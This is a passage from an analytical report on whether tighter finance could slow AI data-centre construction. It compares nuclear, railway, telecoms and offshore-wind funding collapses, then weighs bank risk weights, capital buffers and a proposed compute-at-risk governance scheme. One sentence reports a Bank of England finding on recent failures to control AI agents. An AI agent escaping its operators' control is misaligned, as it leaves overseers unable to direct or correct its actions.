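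The utilities had promised to repay the bonds whether or not the plants worked. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that many of them had lacked the legal power to make that promise. Financial History (2022) explains that state law let them buy electricity, but the contracts committed them to pay for a plant's "capability", even if it generated none. The utilities stopped paying, and that summer the consortium defaulted on the whole $2.25 billion, the largest municipal default in American history at the time.

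Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer. Electricity customers lost money too. OPALCO's *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle* says the small co-operative's share was $45 million over 30 years, enough to require a 60% price increase, and that OPALCO filed for bankruptcy protection. Investors in plants 1, 2 and 3 fared much better because federal courts upheld those plants' separate agreements with Bonneville. As a result, the region's customers will be paying for unfinished reactors until 2044, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council.

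The default came after the cancellations, so it cannot have caused them. Credit mattered earlier, when overruns forced the consortium to keep seeking more money and investors began to doubt that it could raise it. The default also didn't shut the consortium out of the bond market for good, though the consortium didn't go back to building reactors. In 1989, before it had settled with everyone who had lost money in 1983, it was preparing to sell $450 million of new bonds to replace expensive old ones.

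Plants 1 and 4 were both unfinished reactors, but their investors fared differently because the promised backstop held up in court for only one of them. Lenders to AI companies rely on similar promises, and Oracle's dispute over its New Mexico site raises the same question of whether they can be enforced.

### Finance and its rivals

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, after spending about $10 billion on them. Utilities cited lower forecasts of demand in about half the cases. They blamed a lack of capital alone for five cancellations and said it had contributed to another 39. Changing safety rules contributed to 37 but were never the only reason. Cheaper alternatives contributed to 18, and state authorities blocked six reactors by refusing permission.

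These explanations come from the utilities themselves, which had little reason to admit managing a project badly. The agency checked the explanations against industry-wide data and found those about demand and capital plausible. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, also listed slower demand first and difficulty with financing second, and added shortages of skilled workers and low productivity.

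Slower growth in demand fits the timing best. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, a post by Koomey and Nathan Hultman, shows that electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3% after the oil shock of 1973. Over the ten years it might take to plan and build a reactor, 7% growth doubles demand, while 3% growth raises it by a third. Utilities like to have 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. In 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above through 1984.

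Lower demand forecasts and tight finance also reinforced each other. A utility short of cash still had a legal duty to supply its customers, but once its forecasts fell, it could cancel a reactor to save money without putting that supply at risk.

Reactors had meanwhile become much more expensive. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* compared plants that utilities began in 1966–67 with those they began in 1974–75. The inflation-adjusted cost rose from about $700 to $3,100 per kilowatt of capacity. Three quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land, and the other quarter from costs that depend on time, including interest.

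The share of interest was small despite high rates because much of the interest only compensated lenders for inflation. If a utility pays 12% while prices rise by 10%, the real rate is about 2%, and twelve years of construction add 13 cents to each dollar in constant money. Real rates on reactor loans were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. But the utility's debts still grew at 12% a year, while it earned nothing from the plant. High nominal rates could therefore leave a utility severely short of cash even when borrowing was cheap in real terms. The study found that time-related costs did cause much of the increase in reported costs, which include inflation.

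Researchers still disagree about whether to count interest as part of a reactor's cost. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries by overnight cost, which is what a reactor would cost if it were built overnight and incurred no interest. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their findings that costs rose much faster in the United States than in most of the other countries and fell in South Korea, and that nuclear power therefore has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

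Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that reactors take years to build, so leaving out interest hides the cost of delay, which is one of the main reasons investors consider reactors risky. They also pointed out that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Gilbert and colleagues made similar criticisms. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that interest rates and financing arrangements differ so much between countries and decades that including them would obscure any trend in the cost of construction itself.

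Overnight cost excludes financing, so it is the better measure of whether reactors became harder to build but cannot show how much damage expensive credit did. The two sides are closer on the American record than their tone suggests, since both accept that overnight costs rose there, a problem that cheap loans would not have solved. In *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (Reimers 2016), Lovering said these costs rose even after correcting for longer construction times.

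Analysts disagree more sharply about Three Mile Island. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that the accident sharply increased delays and costs for plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet, and that the country stopped building reactors as a result. Hultman and Koomey (2013) had already pointed out that 40% of all American cancellations came before the accident. Koomey also notes that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident can therefore explain much of the delay and added cost at half-built plants, but not the collapse in orders. Part of its effect was also financial, because new safety rules lengthened construction and so increased the interest that accumulated.

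Management also affected costs and construction times. Some utilities began construction with as little as a tenth of the design complete, then had to pay for changes to a half-built plant. The Energy Information Administration's cost study found that utilities that managed their own construction had lower costs and learned more from experience. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took only six years to build, even though the Three Mile Island accident happened during its construction, which suggests that the rules introduced after the accident did not make long delays inevitable.

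The evidence that state regulators were to blame is mixed. When a utility cancelled a plant, commissions usually passed most of the loss on to customers and taxpayers rather than investors, at least until 1982. Their power over electricity prices mattered more. According to the cancellation study, a commission that wanted a plant could always fund it by letting the utility charge more. Some cancellations that utilities blamed on finance therefore also resulted from regulators' decisions not to raise bills.

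Finance was probably a major cause of the cancellations, but mostly because it affected plants that already had other problems. Only five of 100 utility decisions were attributed to capital alone. A utility with growing demand and a reactor on schedule would have been much more likely to survive high interest rates.

### What made the stall last

By the mid-1980s interest rates had fallen and most utilities' finances had recovered, but utilities ordered no new plants. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, concluded in 1984 that nuclear power was "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider". In 1989 the GAO still found high costs and strong public opposition, and reported that a new plant could take up to 15 years. A 1978 law had also opened the market to independent power producers, so utilities could instead buy electricity from companies whose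 investors, rather than customers, bore the risk of cost overruns.

Few of these conditions apply fully to data centres. Suppose a site takes two years to build and its owner borrows at 10%. Interest during construction adds about 11 cents to each dollar of construction cost, and another year of delay adds about six more. On a $45 billion site, that extra year adds about $2.7 billion in interest, which is substantial but far less than the doubling of costs at reactors.

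Delay can also hurt a data centre because its chips become outdated whether or not they have power. If chips have a useful life of five years, waiting a year for a grid connection uses up a fifth of it. An owner who has not yet bought the chips avoids this loss and can buy newer ones later. Koomey and colleagues distinguish between reactors, which are built one at a time on site, and mass-produced goods such as solar panels, whose costs fall as factories make more of them. Data-centre buildings are somewhat like reactors, but chips are mass-produced. Waiting therefore usually gets a buyer more computing power for the same money, whereas utilities that waited faced a more expensive reactor.

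A loss of credit would also affect AI sooner. America's nuclear output kept growing long after orders for reactors stopped, whereas new chips would run short within about a year. If nobody financed more, the total number in use would start to shrink within several years as old chips wore out or became too inefficient to run. But because construction times are short, AI companies could also start building again soon after credit returned.

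Weak demand is the condition that could most easily recur. A data-centre owner doesn't have to forecast demand as far ahead as a utility did, but CoreWeave's leases of 15 years or more still commit it to a long forecast. If customers' spending on AI grew much more slowly than builders expect, lenders would face the same surplus of capacity that utilities faced in 1975, and lower interest rates would not bring the orders back. Public opposition could recur too, and local restrictions on data centres were already spreading in 2026. But a frontier developer has no substitute for computing power as convenient as the coal plants and independent producers that replaced nuclear orders. As long as its customers are willing to pay, it has a strong reason to return to lenders as soon as they will lend to it.

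## Railways after 1845 and telecoms after 2000: crashes that left networks behind

American nuclear construction stalled for decades after its funding ran short. British railways in the 1840s and American telecoms around 2000 also lost their funding, and their investors lost heavily, but rail and internet traffic kept growing on the networks those investors had paid for. Whether AI would also keep growing after a crash depends largely on how much of what its lenders have financed would still be useful a few years later.

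### Shares bought in instalments

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament before it could build, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Companies had opened about 2,000 miles of line by the end of 1843. Good harvests, rising railway dividends and low interest rates then set off a rush of new schemes. The Bank of England, still a private company with shareholders to satisfy, cut its lending rate from 4% to 2.5% in September 1844. Huang and Thomas (2016) conclude in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, a history on the Bank's staff blog, that the Bank's aggressive lending helped fuel the boom in railway shares.

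Most new companies sold partly paid shares. The buyer put down a deposit, usually about 10%, and paid the rest in instalments when the company made "calls" during construction. This magnified gains and losses. If a buyer had paid £2 towards a £20 share and investors then decided that the fully paid share would be worth £22, the £2 stake would be worth about £4, so a 10% rise would have doubled the buyer's money. *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2011) found that people who subscribed to new railways in 1845 and sold on the first day of trading made 107% on average, after allowing for the movement of the market. If they had paid in full at the start, they would have made about 7%.

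At the end of 1845 the stock exchange listed 186 new railways. Their investors had promised £158 million and paid £15.6 million, enough to complete 18 or 19 railways. A company could sue shareholders who missed a call for further payment, or take back their shares. Campbell found that shareholders were more likely to miss a call when it exceeded what the share would be worth after they paid, which suggests that some treated their shares as options they could abandon. Investors were therefore least likely to pay what they had promised when a railway's prospects had worsened and it most needed the cash.

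Few of these investors were novices. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used subscriber lists that Parliament had printed and found that merchants put up about 31% of the capital, while clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors, put up about 1%.

Anthropic's lenders also promised to provide their money in stages. Staged payment saves interest, but it leaves the builder exposed if funders can't or won't pay.

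### The crisis of 1847

Railway shares peaked on 8 August 1845. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, the Bank of England raised its rate on 16 October and a long decline followed. By April 1850 shares had lost 66% of their value. Calls, which were demands for instalments due on shares, made the decline worse because investors sold some shares to pay the instalments on others. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that in the week of a call, a share fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares. Over five weeks the fall was only 4.7%, so part of the one-week fall reflected a temporary shortage of cash.

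The wider financial crisis began after harvests failed in 1846 and Britain paid for imported food in gold, which drained the Bank of England's reserves. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank issue only £14 million of notes without gold behind them, so it could not simply print more when demand for cash rose. The Bank raised interest rates and restricted lending in April 1847. A better harvest then ruined merchants who had bet on expensive corn, and their failures spread to the firms that had lent to them. In the "Week of Terror" of 17–23 October, several banks closed or stopped paying depositors.

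On 25 October the government allowed the Bank to exceed its limit on issuing notes. The Bank offered to lend against approved securities at 8%, as The Spectator reported that week. The permission calmed the panic so quickly that the Bank never had to use it.

### Construction peaked after share prices

The table's figures for spending and open lines come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). The figures for authorisations come from the same work and from FRED's *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*.

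| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment (£ million) | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5,345 |
| 1849 | 16 | 24.8 | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 6,621 |
| 1851 | 135 | 9.9 | 6,890 |
| 1852 | 244 | 9.7 | 7,336 |
| 1853 | 940 | 10.2 | 7,639 |

Railway investment peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites an estimate that investment that year was 6.7% of Britain's GDP. The $700 billion that analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend in 2026 is a little over 2% of US GDP.

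Odlyzko argues that the crisis of 1847 barely affected railway investment, and takes this as evidence that monetary policy can do little against a powerful collective delusion. But his own figures suggest a slower effect, with investment falling by a quarter in 1848 and standing 70% below its peak by 1850. In October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction. Some of the fall would have happened anyway as companies finished their lines, and disappointing revenues also discouraged new ones, so the figures can't isolate the effect of tight credit. But they give no reason to expect investment to stop immediately when money becomes scarce.

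Railway companies kept building partly because they had already spent so much. Suppose a line will cost £1 million and earn £20,000 a year. Nobody would start it for a 2% return. But if the company has already spent £600,000, the remaining £400,000 earns 5%, which investors of the time considered a good return on shares. Finishing the line then makes sense, even though starting it was a mistake. The same reasoning applies to a data centre that has its building and power connection but lacks some of its chips, though not to one that is only planned.

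Parliament authorised 9,768 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848. By the end of 1852 the network had grown by about 5,300 miles, a little over half of that total. Odlyzko puts the share at about 60%, but his total of almost 12,000 miles seems to include the 2,000 open before the boom. The *Abandonment of Railways Act, 1850* let companies apply to abandon lines if the holders of three fifths of the shares represented at a meeting agreed (Irish Statute Book). The unbuilt miles therefore include both lines that companies abandoned and lines they had only postponed.

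### Who paid for the railways

The finished lines were poor investments. Promoters had promised they would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, estimates that they cost 50–100% more than promised and mostly brought in £1,000–1,500. Many served thinly populated districts, and others competed with existing railways. Campbell and Turner used timetables to calculate whether passengers could avoid each stretch of line by taking another route. They found no alternative for 67% of the stretches in 1843, but for only 29% by 1850.

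Ordinary shareholders bore most of the loss. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had once traded at £120 and were worth £20 by the end of 1849. Holders of railway bonds and preference shares, which had an earlier claim on profits, almost always did well, and so did the shareholders of companies that larger railways had bought during the boom. The railways could therefore keep running without their creditors taking them over.

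Total railway revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1857, including the worst years of the crash. But revenue per mile, a better measure of whether the network was too large, fell from about £2,500 in 1845 to £1,830 in 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856. Investment was still only £10.9 million in 1860, a quarter of its peak. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, finds that the next boom, of the 1860s, added about as much track as the first.

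Even if the network was valuable, the boom may not have been a good way to pay for it. *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) discusses the historian Mark Casson's estimate that a better-designed network could have cost 25–35% less. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) quotes Odlyzko's view that it is debatable whether the public gained more from the 1860s boom than investors lost.

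### Fibre after 2000

American telecoms companies relied far more on debt than the railways had. After Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1996, new and old companies borrowed to lay optical fibre across the country and under the oceans. In July 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told senators that the industry owed about $1 trillion. The long-distance fibre networks accounted for only part of that debt, and Odlyzko puts their cost on the order of $100 billion.

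The companies had greatly overestimated demand. Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, but executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, claimed that it was growing about tenfold a year, which over three years would produce a thousandfold increase instead of an eightfold one. Engineers were also learning to send more wavelengths of light down each strand of fibre, so carriers could meet the growth that did occur with the strands already in use. By most estimates from the time, carriers had equipped no more than about a tenth of the long-distance fibre in the United States to carry data, and much of the rest stayed unused for years.

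With so much spare capacity, the wholesale price of bandwidth on busy routes such as London to New York fell by around 90% within a few years. This ruined companies that had borrowed expecting much higher prices. Global Crossing, which owned a network of undersea and overland cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion of debt, after disclosing a huge accounting fraud. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history until Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Williams Communications, XO and 360networks also went bankrupt.

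Capital spending by American telecoms companies fell by about half between 2000 and 2003. It began to recover in 2004 but was still below its 2000 peak two decades later. Internet traffic nevertheless kept growing throughout the crash.

Bankruptcy allowed new owners to take over the cables without the old debts. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised Global Crossing, which values all the company's shares at about $400 million. The old shareholders got nothing, and the creditors recovered only a small part of what they had lent. Because the new owners didn't have to earn a return on the original cost, they could sell bandwidth at prices that would have bankrupted the builders. Video services such as YouTube, founded in 2005, later grew partly because bandwidth had become very cheap, but they also depended on faster home connections, which other companies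 had to finance separately.

### Offshore wind in 2022 and 2023

Offshore wind developers ran into trouble before construction rather than after it. Many had agreed to sell electricity at fixed prices when interest rates were low, but rates and equipment costs rose in 2022 and 2023. The Swedish company Vattenfall stopped work on Norfolk Boreas, off the English coast, in July 2023, saying costs had risen by up to 40%. It later sold its Norfolk projects to the German company RWE. In October 2023 the Danish developer Ørsted cancelled Ocean Wind 1 and 2, off New Jersey, citing higher interest rates and supply-chain delays.

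Two New York projects returned quickly. State regulators refused in October 2023 to raise the prices for Empire Wind 1 and Sunrise Wind, so the developers gave up their contracts and bid again. By June 2024 they had new ones:

| Project | Old price per megawatt-hour | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind 1 | $118.38 | $155.00 | 31% |
| Sunrise Wind | $110.37 | $146.00 | 32% |

The developers held the sea-bed leases and had done years of planning, but they still needed a customer willing to pay more. New York was willing because it had set targets for renewable power. Data-centre owners locked into fixed rents face a similar squeeze. An owner who has not yet built could cancel and look for a tenant at a higher rent, but this works only if AI companies still want the capacity at that price.

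### What a new owner of AI chips would get

After a crash in AI finance, lenders or buyers could take over data centres for much less than they cost to build. A new owner with little debt would keep the chips running as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity, staff and repairs. Computing power could then become cheaper even as construction stopped, as bandwidth did after the telecoms crash. Frontier developers with cash could rent more of it. The effect of a slowdown on safety depends partly on whether that would speed up AI later.

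The surplus would not last as long as the fibre did. Suppose a piece of equipment has a useful life of L years, and that new equipment does a fraction g more work per dollar each year. A rough estimate of the share of its original value that remains after t years is

V = (1 − t/L) / (1 + g)^t

The top of the fraction is the share of the equipment's working life that remains, and the bottom is how much more work a buyer could get from new equipment for the same money. We assume that chips last six years and improve by 40% a year. We assume that fibre lasts 25 years and does not improve, because owners can increase a strand's capacity by replacing the electronics at its ends.

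| Age | Chips | Fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 96% |
| 2 years | 34% | 92% |
| 4 years | 9% | 84% |

These figures are illustrations, not market prices. Fibre sold for far less than this after 2000 because there was too much of it, but it could still carry data when demand caught up. Chips could lose value more slowly than in the formula if factories can't make enough new ones, though that is less likely in a crash, when other buyers have cancelled their orders. Railway track wears out too, but the most expensive parts of a line, such as its land, cuttings, bridges and tunnels, can last more than a century.

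Data centres combine both kinds of asset. Suppose $30 billion of a $45 billion site pays for computing equipment and $15 billion for the building, cooling and power supply, which last as long as fibre. After four years the equipment would be worth about $2.6 billion and the rest about $12.6 billion, so the site would have kept roughly a third of its original value. This helps explain why investors in late 2026 wanted the steepest discounts on loans for chips.

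The surviving parts could still save a later builder a lot of time. Waiting for a grid connection was among the main causes of delay in 2026, and an abandoned site that already has one could receive new chips years before a site that has to wait for power. But a building designed for older chips may need new cooling and wiring, since racks of newer chips draw several times as much power. A remote site chosen for cheap electricity may also suit training better than serving customers who want fast responses.

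A short crash would therefore leave AI developers with cheap computing power and many sites ready for new chips. If lenders stayed away for five years or more, most of the chips would be obsolete, and developers would have to raise new money to replace them, the most expensive part of every site.

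## Raising capital requirements on loans for AI infrastructure

The slumps in reactor, railway and fibre finance were unplanned, but a government that wanted to slow AI deliberately could start with bank lending, which it already regulates in detail. Regulators set how much capital banks must hold, and can require more for some kinds of loan than for others. If they required more for data centre and chip loans, banks would charge more for those loans or make fewer of them. A moderate increase would raise borrowing costs by less than the market did in the autumn of 2026, while a very large one would cause much of the lending to move outside the banks.

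### The arithmetic of a risk weight

A bank's capital, its owners' money, absorbs the first losses when loans go bad. The capital a loan requires is

required capital = loan × risk weight × capital ratio

The capital ratio applies to the whole bank, while the risk weight depends on the kind of loan. A loan with a 50% weight counts as half its size, and a loan with a 150% weight counts as one and a half times its size.

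Suppose a bank with a 12% capital ratio lends $10 billion to the owner of a data centre. At a risk weight of 100%, the bank must fund $1.2 billion of the loan with capital. If regulators raise the weight to 150%, it must fund $1.8 billion that way, replacing $0.6 billion of borrowed money with shareholders' money. If depositors and bondholders accept 5% a year and shareholders expect 12%, the change costs the bank 7% of $0.6 billion, or $42 million a year. To recover that, it must charge the borrower 42 basis points more. At these rates, every extra 100 percentage points of risk weight adds 84 basis points to the loan's interest rate.

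| Risk weight | Capital behind a $10 billion loan | Change in yearly cost compared with a 100% weight |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | $0.78 billion | −29 basis points |
| 100% | $1.2 billion | 0 |
| 130% | $1.56 billion | +25 basis points |
| 150% | $1.8 billion | +42 basis points |
| 400% | $4.8 billion | +252 basis points |
| 833% | $10 billion | +616 basis points |
| 1,250% | $15 billion | No loan |

The real increase at 150% could be smaller. A bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders may accept a return below 12%, and competition may stop it from passing on the full cost. But even 42 basis points is little more than a third of the rise in data-centre project spreads over three months of autumn 2026. On a ten-year loan for a $45 billion site, a rate of 7.42% instead of 7% raises the yearly payment by 2%. An owner with a fixed budget would therefore build a site 2% smaller, a reduction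 equal to about five days of OpenAI's recent growth in computing power.

A risk weight of 1,250% would effectively ban these loans. Under the international minimum capital ratio of 8%, a bank would need capital equal to the full loan. At a 12% ratio, it would need $15 billion of its owners' money to lend $10 billion, and no bank would make that loan.

Risk weights also matter less to some banks than to others. Regulators set a separate leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with everything it has lent or invested, regardless of risk. In July 2026 this was the stricter test for three of Britain's seven large banks, according to FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements*. Such a bank has more capital than its risk weights require, so the weight on its AI loans could rise somewhat without the bank having to raise more capital.

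### Ways of singling out AI loans

American regulators have already drafted risk weights that would apply to every industry but vary widely among AI borrowers. According to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a guide to the proposals by the law firm Simpson Thacher, the largest banks would apply a weight of 65% to loans to companies they rate as investment grade, and loans to other companies would stay at 100%. Project finance, in which the lender depends on the income of a single project, would carry 130% until the project earns enough to cover its debt payments and 100% afterwards. Smaller banks would apply 95% to almost all of these loans.

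If an unfinished data centre counts as project finance, a $10 billion loan to its owner would need $1.56 billion of capital, twice as much as the same loan to an investment-grade hyperscaler. The extra capital would add about 55 basis points a year to the cost of the loan. Raising the risk weight on unfinished data centres from 130% to 150% would then add only about 17 basis points more. The weight would also affect the bank before construction begins, because the proposals treat 40% of any money a bank has firmly promised but not yet paid out as a loan. At the 130% weight, a $10 billion promise to the same project would need $624 million of capital from the day the bank made it.

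Regulators can also raise the capital ratio for loans to one sector instead of changing the risk weight. Switzerland introduced such a buffer for home mortgages in 2013. A 2.5% buffer on AI loans would raise the capital required for the $10 billion loan by $250 million. Supervisors usually intend to raise a sector buffer during a boom and release it in a slump. This suits financial stability, but it would end the restraint on AI just when lending was weakest.

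A concentration limit restricts the amount of lending rather than its price. If a bank with $100 billion of capital could lend at most a quarter of it to AI infrastructure, it could make two $10 billion loans but not a third, whatever the borrower offered to pay. Banks already set themselves similar limits. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, citing the Financial Times, describes how JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months trying to spread a $38 billion package of loans for Oracle-linked data centres among more lenders. Some banks reportedly offered their loans at a discount.

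Banks near their limits also use significant risk transfers, in which they keep a loan but pay a credit fund or insurer to bear some of the losses. A legal limit would have to specify whether the transferred part still counts. If that part didn't count, a bank could keep lending as long as it found someone to take the risk. The American proposals would make some of these deals easier by setting clear rules for notes that banks sell to investors to cover loan losses.

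Stress tests are a less direct tool. Supervisors imagine a severe slump, estimate each bank's losses and require enough capital to survive them. A scenario in which AI borrowers default could make their loans more expensive to hold without any change in the official risk weights. If the $10 billion loan lost 20% of its value in the scenario, the $2 billion loss would exceed the $1.2 billion of capital behind it. The Bank of England seems to be considering a similar approach. Milliken and Seers report that Katharine Braddick, a deputy governor, called making sure the financial system could withstand a turn against AI "a very live part of our supervision".

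### What happened when regulators singled out other loans

In 2013 American regulators issued guidance asking banks to apply stricter standards to leveraged loans, which are risky loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. The guidance did not change any risk weights. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that it mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had clarified what they expected. Much of the lending then moved to non-banks. These lenders did not appear to offer laxer terms, but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new loans.

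The banks may therefore have kept financing the same kinds of company indirectly. Borrowing doesn't fall when companies only switch lenders, so the guidance is good evidence that regulators can push banks out of a market, but not that they can shrink the market.

A closer precedent for the 150% weight comes from commercial property. Since 2015 American banks have had to apply that weight to some risky construction loans. Developers can avoid it by meeting several conditions, including contributing money or property worth at least 15% of the project's value. The rule therefore affects how developers finance projects as well as what their loans cost. A hyperscaler could easily qualify for a similar exemption for AI. CoreWeave, which planned to borrow more than 90% of the cost of its next chips, would have to put in more of its own money or pay the higher rate.

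In 2022 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, set a near-prohibitive risk weight of 1,250% for the riskiest crypto-assets. It also capped a bank's total holdings of the riskier kinds at 2% of its core capital. Banks owned little crypto before this, so their caution afterwards is weak evidence of the rule's effect. Crypto trading continued through exchanges and funds that bank capital rules don't cover.

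In 2023 American regulators proposed the same 1,250% weight for a bank's stake in an investment fund when the bank could not find out enough about what the fund owned. The 2026 proposals dropped the idea. In both cases regulators reserved the weight for assets that could become worthless or that a bank could not properly examine. A loan to a finished data centre with a paying tenant is much easier to value, so regulators would struggle to justify a 1,250% weight as protection against losses. Whether they could justify it by the dangers of AI depends on their legal powers.

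### Proposals to limit losses and proposals to limit AI

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, wants stricter limits on who can invest in data-centre debt. Its *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* calls on the federal government to keep pension funds and other large investors away from speculative securities linked to data centres. It suggests making pension funds sell these securities, giving fund managers stricter legal duties to savers, or requiring funds to report more about what they own.

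The proposal is meant to protect savers from a crash. It does not concern bank capital, and the argument for it does not depend on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Even so, forced sales could slow construction. If pension funds had to sell their data-centre securities, prices would fall and yields would rise until other investors wanted to buy. Existing data centres would keep operating, but owners of new ones would have to offer the higher yield. Reporting rules would have a weaker effect unless the figures frightened investors.

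There seems to be no well-known proposal to raise bank capital requirements to slow AI for safety reasons, although a lesser-known one may exist. People who want to slow AI have mostly asked for limits on training, chips or the release of models, while those who want to restrict AI lending have mostly worried about banks and savers.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that oversight of AI resembles oversight of banks before 2008, when supervisors examined institutions one at a time and missed risks building up across the industry. Mehta borrows the idea of buffers from bank regulation, but the buffers proposed for AI developers consist of safety work and restrictions rather than money. A developer with a riskier model would have to do more testing, pay for more independent audits, isolate the model from networks or deploy it more slowly.

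The counterpart of a bank's risk-weighted lending is a model's "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many people and systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. A model with half the leading autonomy and a tenth of the leading reach would count as 5% of its training compute. Mehta would also adjust the buffers for the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more credit for independent experts who have fuller access, and for a score of how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Buffers would also tighten when AI capabilities advanced quickly across the industry.

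This scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot for models that developers use internally, and it would not limit how much banks could lend. It suits AI safety better than a risk weight does because it depends on what a model can do and how well its developer has tested it. A bank's risk weight depends on the loan, so two data centres with the same finances would face the same capital charge even if one trained frontier models and the other stored hospital records.

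Regulators could apply the higher risk weight only to loans for sites that train frontier models, but owners can rent the same chips to a different customer next year. A broad definition would make ordinary cloud services more expensive, and a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

### Britain and America are lowering capital requirements

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it made stress more likely to spread. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the Bank put hyperscalers' AI-related exposure at more than $4 trillion. The same day, the Bank set out plans to lower British banks' capital requirements to free up around £100 billion of lending capacity.

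Takvim's *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından yapay zeka uyarısı! Küresel risk artıyor* (2026) reports that the capital requirement would fall from 13.1% to 12.8% of risk-weighted assets for the major banks together, and from 13.6% to 13% for large banks that lend mostly within Britain. With changes to the leverage rules included, the total reduction for the major banks is worth about 50 basis points.

In December 2025 the Bank of England warned about AI share prices and made the first cut in British bank capital requirements since the 2008 financial crisis, according to Insurance Journal.

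The Bank's warning about AI debt can be reconciled with the cut in capital requirements, because much of that debt is held by bond investors and foreign lenders, while the cut is meant to help British households and businesses borrow. The cut would also do little for AI borrowers. Reducing the capital ratio by 0.3 percentage points lowers the capital behind a $10 billion loan by $30 million and the loan's yearly cost by about two basis points.

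According to *İngiltere Merkez Bankası, yapay zeka ve Orta Doğu risklerine dikkat çekti* (2026), the Bank also kept a separate 2% buffer, which it can release in a downturn, and argued that deeper cuts would leave banks less able to absorb shocks. But its plans do not include higher capital requirements for AI loans. The Financial Stability Report discusses recent failures to control AI agents as a source of cyber and operational risk to the financial system. It also credits AI investment with supporting global growth, which does not support restricting it.

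On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies published three proposals to revise bank capital rules, and they took comments until 18 June. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) presents the proposals as a way to match capital more closely to risk. Kress (2026), in *Courting Crisis*, calculates that the largest banks would need $88 billion less capital and that the capital ratio across the banking system would fall from 13.4% to about 12.9%.

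For AI, the 65% risk weight matters more than the lower capital ratio. The weight would cut the cost of lending to a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating by about 29 basis points, while the lower ratio would cut it by only three or four. Officials at the agencies want more lending in general, and their plan would help the richest AI builders most.

Members of the Fed's board disagree about the proposed cuts to banks' capital requirements. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, says strict requirements have pushed lending into less regulated companies. Michael Barr, who led a 2024 attempt to raise requirements by 9%, called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise", as Axios' *Wall Street cops propose new slate of easier big bank rules* reports.

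Critics also doubt that the cuts would increase lending. Rodriguez Valladares (2026) told Congress that there was little credible evidence that they would. Kress notes that the largest banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026, and that American banks lent more between 2009 and 2016 while increasing their capital. Simpson Thacher estimates that the lower weights could free up to $441 billion of corporate lending capacity at the largest banks, but concedes that banks may use part of it for shareholders or other assets.

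If these critics are right, a general rise in capital requirements might barely slow AI, because banks with more capital would keep lending. A higher risk weight on AI loans alone should have more effect. Kress argues that banks shift towards assets whose risk weights are low relative to their returns. A bank that had to hold more capital against data-centre loans could therefore lend to another industry instead.

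### Loans that move outside the banks

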